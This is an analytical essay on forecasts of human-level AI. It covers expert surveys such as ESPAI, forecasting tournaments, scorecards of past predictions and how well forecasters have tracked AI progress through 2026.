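The finding that experts and non-experts make similar AI predictions is now much weaker. In June 2015, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* warned that the similarity was in doubt "due to errors in the analysis." The warning doesn't specify the errors, so a reader can't tell whether correcting them would make the experts look better or worse. People still cite the original finding, but it is unestablished.

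Even if experts' and outsiders' predictions had matched, this would have been weak evidence that the experts knew nothing, because journalists and other outsiders often get their dates by asking experts. If a reporter hears "20 years" from a professor and repeats it, the two dates will match regardless of how much the professor knows.

The similarity between new predictions and failed ones has a different problem, because predictions of short waits fail first. A prediction made in 1980 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 32 years away. A 1980 prediction of 60 years would not be among the failures, however poor the reasoning behind it. A collection of failed predictions will therefore contain many that put AI about 20 years away, and a new forecast of 20 years will resemble them whether or not it rests on better evidence.

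Predictions of human-level AI differ by about a century, which means that many of them must be wrong by decades. AI Impacts points out that they can still be informative as a group. If ten people name ten different years between 2030 and 2120, at least nine are wrong, but the middle of their range could still be close.

Some forecasters who seem to disagree may be predicting different events. When an interviewer asked about machines "roughly as good as humans," the AI researcher Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on the same principles as people, regardless of what it can do. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, replaced the question with one about machines that could do around 80% of human jobs. If a database recorded only the years they gave, they would appear to disagree about timing, even though they had answered different questions.

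Predictions show a weak tendency to place human-level AI about 20 years away, though AI Impacts saw little evidence that a bias causes this. Predicting the same wait year after year can be reasonable if the chance of human-level AI arriving in a given year, assuming it has not already arrived, stays constant. AI Impacts also found that old and new predictions gave fairly similar waits, except for the very oldest, and considered this weak evidence that newer forecasters were not learning much from events.

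### The predictions that people quote

The oldest predictions are the famous ones. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

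Many computer scientists were less optimistic than these lines, which histories of AI often use to show that the whole field was wildly optimistic. In 1972 Donald Michie, who had worked on codebreaking with Turing during the war, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Hardly anyone expected it within ten years. The rest split fairly evenly among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, so most of them expected to wait until at least about 2022. The 20-year forecasts were wrong, but it is too early to judge those of more than 50 years.

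Simon and Minsky were among the most respected people in the field, but their bold predictions weren't typical. A confident scientist's early date makes a better magazine story than "perhaps in fifty years, perhaps not," and a better anecdote once the date has passed. Suppose that only 5% of researchers expect human-level AI within a decade, and that a journalist interviews 20 researchers at random and prints the earliest date. The chance that at least one of the 20 gives a date within the decade is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the printed date will probably be less than ten years away, even though 95% of researchers don't expect human-level AI that soon.

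AI Impacts guessed at the size of such distortions. It put the median date from public statements less than a decade earlier than the median from surveys, and guessed that asking groups unusually optimistic about AI brings the date forward by around two decades. If these guesses are about right, who makes a prediction affects the date more than whether they volunteered it or gave it in a survey.

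### Asking everyone the same question

A survey avoids some of this, because a cautious answer counts as much as a bold one. The longest-running survey of AI researchers is ESPAI, which AI Impacts conducted in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in at least one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 took part.

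According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organizers tried to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions by describing the topic vaguely in the invitation, as "the future of AI progress," and by paying people to take part. The response rate was 15%. An analysis of 199 other surveys suggested that about 10% was normal for a survey sent to so many people, and a more recent survey of AI researchers, with a larger sample, had a response rate of only 4%.

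A 15% response still leaves plenty of room for error. A reader of Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. The arithmetic shows why this matters. If the people who answered give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, and the people who didn't would have given it 30%, the figure for the whole group is:

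(0.15 × 50%) + (0.85 × 30%) = 33%

AI Impacts has good replies, but most of them concern the survey's questions about human extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in disgust. Researchers who had hardly thought about the effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of extinction as everyone else. For the dates, the most useful check compares researchers by where they studied. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as researchers in general, and Grace and colleagues found that they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Correcting for this would make the combined date earlier. This check isn't conclusive, since people may also have stayed away for reasons that no one recorded.

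Another worry, which Sarma and colleagues note, is that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into AI research. A higher response rate wouldn't remove this bias, because the survey asks only people who went into the field. Knowing how to train a neural network also doesn't make someone a good forecaster, and Grace and colleagues themselves say that the answers are not "a reliable guide to objective truth."

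### How far opinion moved

The repeated questions can still show how opinion has moved, even if the dates themselves are poor.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Language models went from obscurity to writing fluent prose between 2016 and 2022, but the forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year. The date for full automation of labor moved later by almost thirty years. It is hard to think of any discovery in those six years that would justify delaying the second date so much while barely changing the first. Some of the movement may be noise from the smaller samples.

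Both dates then became much earlier within about a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were launched. The 2023 survey had added four publication venues, which might have brought in people with different opinions, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect from this, so the change seems to be real. The survey can't show whether the researchers had learned how near human-level AI was or were simply impressed by a product that everyone was talking about.

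Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers changed their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more than their forecasts for specific tasks that might lead to it. The dates for the 32 tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. HLMI's date has more room to move because HLMI is much further off than most of these tasks. But the expected wait for HLMI also fell more in proportion. It fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24, while the waits for the tasks generally fell by less.

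AI Impacts asked the questions again in December 2024 and released the results 21 months later, in September 2026. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, summarizes the respondents' views in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." The summary gives no new year for HLMI or for full automation of labor, so people still quote 2047 and 2116.

### Why 2047 and 2116 come from the same survey

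The researchers put full automation of labor 69 years after HLMI, but it should arrive no later than HLMI. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation.

Respondents were asked only some of the survey's questions, so the contradictory answers may not have come from the same people. The question about HLMI was answered by 1,714 researchers, and the one about full automation of labor by 774. As far as anyone knows, the two groups have much the same opinions about AI.

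Grace and colleagues say that they don't know the cause, but the two questions differ in more than their definitions. For the HLMI question, respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, they had to estimate when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons first may make it harder to imagine that every job can be automated. People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task." Or they may imagine employers actually replacing everyone, although they were told to consider only whether it would be feasible.

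Computing and mathematics was the largest category of occupations that people named, with 91 answers, ahead of science and healthcare. Respondents were AI researchers, so many of them were in effect predicting that their own kind of work would be among the last to be automated.

The gap is much smaller for early dates. The same respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation of labor by 2037. People have little basis for choosing a year fifty or a hundred years away, so a small change in how they picture the event can move their answer by decades.

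Surveys that use the same term aren't necessarily comparable, either. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also asked about "high-level machine intelligence" in 2012 and 2013, in a survey now available as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). But they defined it as a machine able to do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. Their respondents gave even odds of this happening by some date between 2040 and 2050. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a similar date, 2047, for something much harder, so the similarity doesn't mean that opinion stayed the same over the decade.

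### Two ways to ask for a date

The form of the question matters too, even when the definition is identical. ESPAI asks half of its respondents for years and the other half for probabilities:

- with fixed probabilities, people say in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%
- with fixed years, people give the chance that HLMI will be feasible in, usually, 10, 20 and 50 years

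In the 2023 survey, people asked to name years gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, while people asked to name probabilities gave even odds by 2057. The earlier surveys showed the same effect. A person with settled beliefs would give the same forecast whichever way the question was asked.

One possible reason is that a list of 10, 20 and 50 years makes 50 years look like a normal time to wait. People may also avoid probabilities near 100% for anything they are unsure of, and so give 50 years a lower probability than they would if they had to choose the year themselves. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The 2047 figure therefore combines answers from two groups whose dates were, on average, 17 years apart.

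This makes 2047 a poor guide to when HLMI will arrive. The finding that opinion moved is more trustworthy, because the wording, though unreliable, stayed the same between the two surveys. Even the later 2023 figure, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from both groups combined in 2022.

### Turning three answers into a curve

Each respondent gives only three points, so the analysts fill in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero and has one long tail. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year, and the year in which this average reaches 50% is the headline forecast. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the judgments involved in both steps.

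The curve has two adjustable numbers and must pass near three points, so it can't always match a person's answers. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. A gamma curve that matches the first two answers reaches 90% after about 35 years. The researcher thought there was a substantial chance of waiting most of a century, but the curve gives that almost no chance. A curve that came closer to the 100 years would fit the first two answers less well.

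Adamczewski used flexible curves that match all three answers exactly and found that this changed the combined result only slightly, presumably because the errors for different people largely cancel out.

Choosing how to pool the forecasts is harder. Suppose four of ten researchers are certain that HLMI will arrive by 2050, while the other six each give it a 10% chance by 2050, 20% by 2060 and 50% by 2090. The average probability is 46% by 2050 and 52% by 2060, so it passes 50% around 2057, a date that the confident minority has moved a long way. If we instead take the median probability for each year, the combined forecast reaches 50% only in 2090, however confident the other four are.

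Adamczewski used the median, mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. He called the average, which AI Impacts used, a reasonable option and was unsure that the median was better.

Adamczewski's more important change was to combine HLMI and full automation of labor in one forecast. If the two terms describe the same event, nobody has a good reason to report only one of the dates, but he found that people had reported the HLMI date far more often. A simple average of the two published curves would reach 50% somewhere between 2047 and 2116. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting either year, though the range is too wide to help much with planning.

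He also showed how widely the individual answers spread, which a single combined curve hides. Researchers agreed with each other no more in 2023 than in 2022, though the published graph can suggest that they did. Its band around the combined curve is narrower for 2023 because more people answered, and a larger sample gives a more precise average. Researchers may not realize how much they disagree. When the survey asked how far their own view of HLMI's timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot."

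### Milestones that have come due

The surveys' dates for human-level AI can't be graded yet, but some of their dates for narrower tasks can. Early in 2023 Patrick Levermore graded the forecasts for narrower tasks in the 2016 survey. The median forecasts implied that AI should have been able to do nine of the tasks by then, and Levermore judged that it could do ten. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have made the score worse, and so would dividing every wait by 1.5. So over about the first six years, the researchers were wrong about many individual tasks but showed no strong tendency to predict too early or too late.

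Since then, the largest errors have been in one direction.

| Milestone | Survey | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2016 | about 2022 | Researchers still expected to wait for it in 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Language models could do it by 2023 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2023 | 2045 | Done in 2026 |
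| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |
| The same | 2024 | about 2054 | The same announcement |

In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. The median answer researchers gave in December 2024 was 2054, so it was about 28 years too late. That median still allowed for success by September 2026, but with a probability of only about 4%, assuming that the chance of a solution each year, given none before, was constant.

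The forecast also moved slightly later, by four years, between 2023 and 2024, while AI was getting better at mathematics. The two figures may not come from exactly the same calculation, so the difference could mean little. Still, a year of progress had not led the researchers to expect the result noticeably sooner.

Many others did not predict the event either. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who did predict it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy."

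Forecasts for other kinds of creative work moved faster. In 2016 the researchers gave AI even odds of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2049. AI Impacts found that by 2023 they expected this around 2030. Forecasts for physical work have moved less. In 2023 the researchers expected it to take 17 years before a robot could install the electrical wiring in a new house.

The record doesn't justify moving the 2047 forecast a decade or two earlier on the grounds that the early pioneers' dates were too early and today's researchers' dates are too late. If a milestone arrives 28 years early, the error is visible immediately, but a milestone that arrives 28 years late can't be counted as late until its predicted date has passed. Most of the dates from the 2023 survey are still ahead, so the errors visible in 2026 are mostly cases where AI progressed faster than expected. The famous predictions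 of the 1960s have the opposite bias, because their dates were early enough to have already passed without the predicted milestones.

The survey's definition adds to the effect. It counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could make AI do it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. A single demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but if nobody has built a machine that folds laundry quickly, a defender of the forecast can still say that nobody has tried hard enough. It is therefore easier to show that the researchers predicted too late a date than too early a one.

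Even a fair count of early and late milestones would not show how to correct the date for HLMI, because HLMI requires machines to do *every* task and so arrives only when they can do the last one. Researchers could predict mathematical milestones decades too late and still be right about 2047, if machines can't wire a house or fold a shirt until then.

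## Testing forecasters on questions that have come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast that HLMI will arrive in 2047, but people who make such forecasts often answer nearer questions too, such as how well AI will do on a benchmark by the end of next year. Forecasters are usually scored on these nearer questions instead, and more weight is given to the arrival dates predicted by those who did well. This makes sense only if the scores reflect skill rather than luck, and if skill at questions a year or two away carries over to one that may be decades away.

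In some fields, some people are good at forecasting. A US intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, and by keeping score, its organizers could identify people who did much better than simple baselines. Sarma and colleagues cite this tournament and recommend holding regular ones on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. AI has been harder to forecast. From 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores. Both AI experts and superforecasters expected far too little progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. By the second year the AI researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

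### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, and could win prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organizers used reciprocal scoring for distant questions.

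One aim was to see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. Participants forecast the date of "advanced AI," which had to pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests. The superforecasters' answers moved closer together, but the AI specialists' answers moved further apart. The final medians were 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the specialists, though only nine specialists answered.

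The other aim was to learn whether people who are accurate about the near future hold different views about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025. On four tests, AI did much better than either group had expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

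| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In every row, the experts' probability was two to four times the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, a reader who had trusted both groups equally should now favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from the same surge in language models, and if they count as a single piece of evidence, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

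Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate about climate technology and less accurate about AI.

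This doesn't show up in a total score. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who expects little change will do well on such questions, but that is very little evidence of how well they would do on AI.

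The institute found that accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with people's estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. This is only weak evidence against a link, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly. Suppose the true correlation between skill and some belief is 0.3, and luck accounts for 80% of the variation in scores. Researchers could then expect to see a correlation of 0.3 × √0.2, or 0.13. With 169 people, anything below about 0.15 fails the usual test of statistical significance, so they would probably miss a real link. The analysis also concerned risks rather than arrival dates, and someone can expect AI soon without expecting it to be dangerous.

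The next useful result is due in 2030. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance while the AI specialists gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favor the specialists by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters only slightly, by 99 to 91.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

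LEAP includes questions about milestones far more often than the tournament did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025 that included LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The table combines its result with a later LEAP survey and figures from Todd, a panel member.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
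|---|---|---|
| Hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | Median expert: 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Public: 3 hours; experts: 3.4; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most panelists: 4% | 5.7% |
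| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most panelists | 94% by September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. Forecasters' error on it is very large and would remain under any reasonable measure.

The programming result is less reliable because it rests on so few problems. The experts had expected AI to reach 33% only at the end of 2030, so it seemed to get there five years early. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the set contained 15 problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which is three more problems than 33%.

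Forecasts of the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, show where the panelists may have gone wrong. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The panelists' forecast of 3.5 hours by the end of December implied a doubling about every seven months, but in METR's data since 2023, the horizon at 50% success had doubled every 131 days. At that pace, the 80% horizon would have reached 5.8 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of six.

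The panelists seem to have expected the trend to slow at about the time they were surveyed. The survey ran until May 11, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published the new figure on May 8, so the answer was public before some panelists had finished. In the same survey, the superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks by 2028 and the experts by 2030, so superforecasters don't always predict slower progress than experts.

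A different group forecast 2025 much more accurately. Epoch AI reported on 421 forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals, who had answered an AI Digest survey around the start of the year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and AI reached 40.7%. On a test of machine learning research, where 1 is the level of human experts, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test (they expected 62% and the result was 82%) and overestimated it on a test of fixing software (88% and 80.9%).

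The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement guessed about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterward guessed about 10 points too high. Combining the two groups gave almost exactly the right number.

These forecasters, who expected AI soon, also badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected the annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but Epoch AI's corrected starting figure implies that it grew 4.8 times. Only 58% of the ranges they were 80% confident in contained the actual figure. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to call technology the country's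 most important problem when about 0.6% did.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had expected the least progress. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that if a leader said something would happen in six months, it happened in 6 to 18 months.

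Todd was also judging his own predictions. In March 2025 he had published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. A finding that progress was faster than expected supports that article, but it also counts against his own numbers. He had made five formal forecasts for LEAP. Three of the outcomes were within the range he gave or on course to be, but his forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were much too slow.

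He gives two reasons that could also help other forecasters. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. When a benchmark score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so the score can seem stuck near zero shortly before it rises sharply.

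Todd mostly used LEAP's questions, which the institute had written before anyone knew the answers, and added well-known results in mathematics and business. But several deadlines were still to come in October, and as with ESPAI's milestones, a forecast can be proved wrong before its deadline only if it predicted too little progress. Todd's own forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

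*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) also supports Todd's finding that good forecasters underestimate how fast AI is progressing. It reports that specialized AI systems now match or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. Yet in the summer of 2026, both the best human forecasters and the best AI ones gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Pride or fear of looking foolish can hardly explain the error in AI systems, so a likelier cause is the forecasting method, perhaps the habit of starting from how rarely such things have happened before. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubted that there was a problem at all.

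The rule of thumb about company leaders is less precise than "slightly too fast" suggests, because it allows events to take up to three times as long as the leaders predicted. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, about 22 months after it made the forecast. If the rule also holds for longer forecasts like this one, which is only a guess, the forecast is consistent with powerful AI arriving at any time from early 2027 to autumn 2030.

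### How the choice of predictions decides the verdict

Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that logs "the loudest public predictions about AI." By September 2026 it had logged 11 predictions and settled five, of which one had come true. Company leaders had made three of the four that failed. Dario Amodei had said that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. In *Why Anthropic’s Coding Prediction Hasn’t Panned Out*, written for the news site The Information, Palazzolo and Drew also judged that Amodei's prediction had not come true.

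Todd and the Ledger could both be right. The Ledger counts a claim that comes true a few months late as a miss, just like one that never comes true, while Todd would count it as nearly correct. The Ledger also favors loud claims, and a leader's loudest claim is likely to be the one with the earliest date. Five results, three of them from the same industry in the same year, are too few to support a percentage.

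The Ledger's individual grades need checking too. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training new ones. The Ledger graded him on whether demand for radiologists fell. The number of radiologists grew 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, so his career advice was bad, but that growth doesn't show whether deep learning reads scans better than they do. The one success, Olympiad gold by 2025, comes from a bet that Eliezer Yudkowsky made against the researcher Paul Christiano. The bet shows only that Yudkowsky thought the event more likely than Christiano did, and he could still have thought it improbable.

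The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the best-known personal scorecard. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions through 2050 about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year. He predicted that each event would happen by a certain date, not before a certain date, or not in his lifetime. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) explains that he had seen immense hype about these fields. According to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023), which summarizes a *Los Angeles Times* article, most of his predictions had been "spot-on" after five years.

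Brooks deserves credit for writing down dates and returning to them. But he picked subjects because he thought people were too excited about them, and a doubter will usually be right about such subjects. A prediction that something won't happen before 2035 also looks correct every January unless the thing has already happened. Judging his skill would require comparing his predictions with those of someone who answered "later than people say" to every question.

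Brooks did not put his most important judgment about AI in a form he could grade. In January 2023, according to Slashdot, he wrote that large language models "may find a niche" but were not the foundation for generally intelligent systems, and that people were wrong to see ChatGPT as a sign that everything had changed. His estimate of a niche already looks too low, while his claim about general intelligence may still be right but has no date. To his credit, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes a section on what had surprised him and what he had missed eight years earlier.

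In July 2026, Brooks stopped updating the long tables of his 2018 predictions. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) says that few of the dates were still to come and that many things had gone in directions nobody expected. Brooks will continue the yearly updates with newer predictions that run to 2036.

| Scorecard | How someone chose the predictions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
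| Forecasting Research Institute | Organizers wrote questions in advance on several fields | Forecasters too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology |
| Epoch AI | Organizers wrote questions in advance, many on AI that does AI research | About right on benchmarks, too low on revenue |
| Todd | LEAP questions he had answered, and prominent results | Nearly everyone too slow |
| AI Forecast Ledger | The loudest public claims | Four of five wrong |
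| Brooks | Subjects he considered overhyped | Mostly right to expect delays |

The first two deserve the most weight, because their organizers set the questions before anyone knew the answers and asked everyone the same ones. The institute's results match Todd's finding that superforecasters expected AI capabilities to improve more slowly than they did. Epoch AI's survey neither supports nor contradicts that finding, because it covered a different group. Neither scorecard covers company leaders, so the evidence on them still comes only from Todd's loose rule and the Ledger's tiny sample.

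### From two years to twenty

Even a fairly chosen set of questions covers only a short period, and very few people have a graded record on long-range forecasts. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Most were too vague to grade or lacked probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with.

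Philip Tetlock and colleagues published one of the few direct tests in 2023. In 1988 and 1997, experts had given probabilities for events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes, where specialists had no advantage even at short range. This gives some support to the substitute test, since skill that showed up early lasted longer. But Tetlock and colleagues had chosen subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Hadshar also notes that there is little evidence that superforecasters' advantage extends to technical subjects or to distant dates.

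A small error in a forecast growth rate compounds over time. Suppose that time horizons double every four months and a forecaster thinks they double every seven. After eight months the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.8, which would count as a decent answer on many questions, but after five years it is too low by a factor of 86.

The same error affects arrival dates less. If human-level AI needed ten more doublings, it would arrive in 40 months, and this forecaster would say 70. The predicted wait would be 75% too long whether two doublings remained or twenty. So someone with a modest error about the speed of progress can still give a useful date if they are right about how much progress is needed.

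### Right about the trend, unsure of the finish

Milestone questions mostly test beliefs about speed. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. The two groups scored about the same. The second group did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39).

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that the forecasters as a whole were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for HLMI, which "would naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030. The qualifier "naively" is needed because, by the same reasoning, the accuracy of the late group would indicate that HLMI is on track for some later year. The project's own staff did well in the survey, with Jonas Vollmer 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st out of 413. Their ranks are evidence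 that people who expect HLMI early can judge the pace of AI, but people who expect it late judged it equally well.

One reason is that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Erdil's date is later more because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how much progress is still needed than because he expects slower progress on them.

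Two forecasters might both expect AI to master one new generation of benchmarks a year, but disagree about whether human-level AI will arrive after three generations or twenty. Their arrival dates are 17 years apart, yet for the next two years they will give the same answer to every benchmark question and get the same score, however many questions they are asked.

Brooks (2026) makes a related argument in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, an essay from November. He accepts that machine learning has had "tremendous success after success," but says that nobody knows how far its current techniques can go. He compares it to steam. Steam engines pumped out mines, then drove factories, trains, ocean-going ships and electrical generators, and for almost two centuries anyone who predicted that steam would work for the next application would usually have been right. But steam lost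 to gasoline in cars and was never suitable for airplanes. A forecaster's excellent record of predicting steam's next use would not have helped them foresee which application would need a different engine.

The comparison shows that a trend can end, but not that this one will end before AI reaches human level. Steam's long run could just as easily encourage someone who predicts an early date, since steam did nearly everything its supporters hoped for before it reached its limit. Brooks does not estimate where the limit for machine learning lies.

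### Questions that would separate the two sides

A better test would use questions on which people with early and late dates give different answers. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran that year to find out where experts disagree most about what will happen if AI can automate AI research. The same approach works for arrival dates. Someone with a median around 2030 and someone with a median around 2050 each write down probabilities for a list of events, and then they drop the events to which they gave similar probabilities.

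The table shows how this might look for events by December 31, 2028, if no law or agreement halts AI development first. The probabilities illustrate roughly what each side should expect and are not anyone's published forecasts.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Early date | Late date | If yes, favors early by | If no, favors late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores 90% on a hard mathematics benchmark first published in 2027 | 90% | 80% | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
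| AI completes at least half of 100 month-long projects, drawn at random from companies' real plans, to the satisfaction of the managers who wanted them | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| A leading AI company employs under half as many software engineers as in December 2026 and still releases leading models | 40% | 5% | 8 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue passes $1 trillion | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

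The benchmark question is the easiest to settle, but both sides expect a yes, so that answer would barely help a reader choose between them. The project question is the most useful because it tests the main point on which people like Lifland and Erdil disagree, which is whether success on tidy tests turns into success at ordinary work. It is also the most expensive, since someone has to collect the projects and pay for the attempts. Revenue is free to check. To reach $1 trillion from its July 2026 level of $100 billion, it would have to grow about 2.6 times a year, much more slowly than in 2025. But AI could also earn that much by helping workers rather than replacing them, so a yes is only moderate evidence for an early date.

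LEAP already includes one such question. The median expert gave a 5% chance that by the end of 2027 there would be three companies worth at least $10 billion each with five or fewer full-time employees, and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Anyone who expects AI to run most office work by 2028 should give a much higher probability for 2027.

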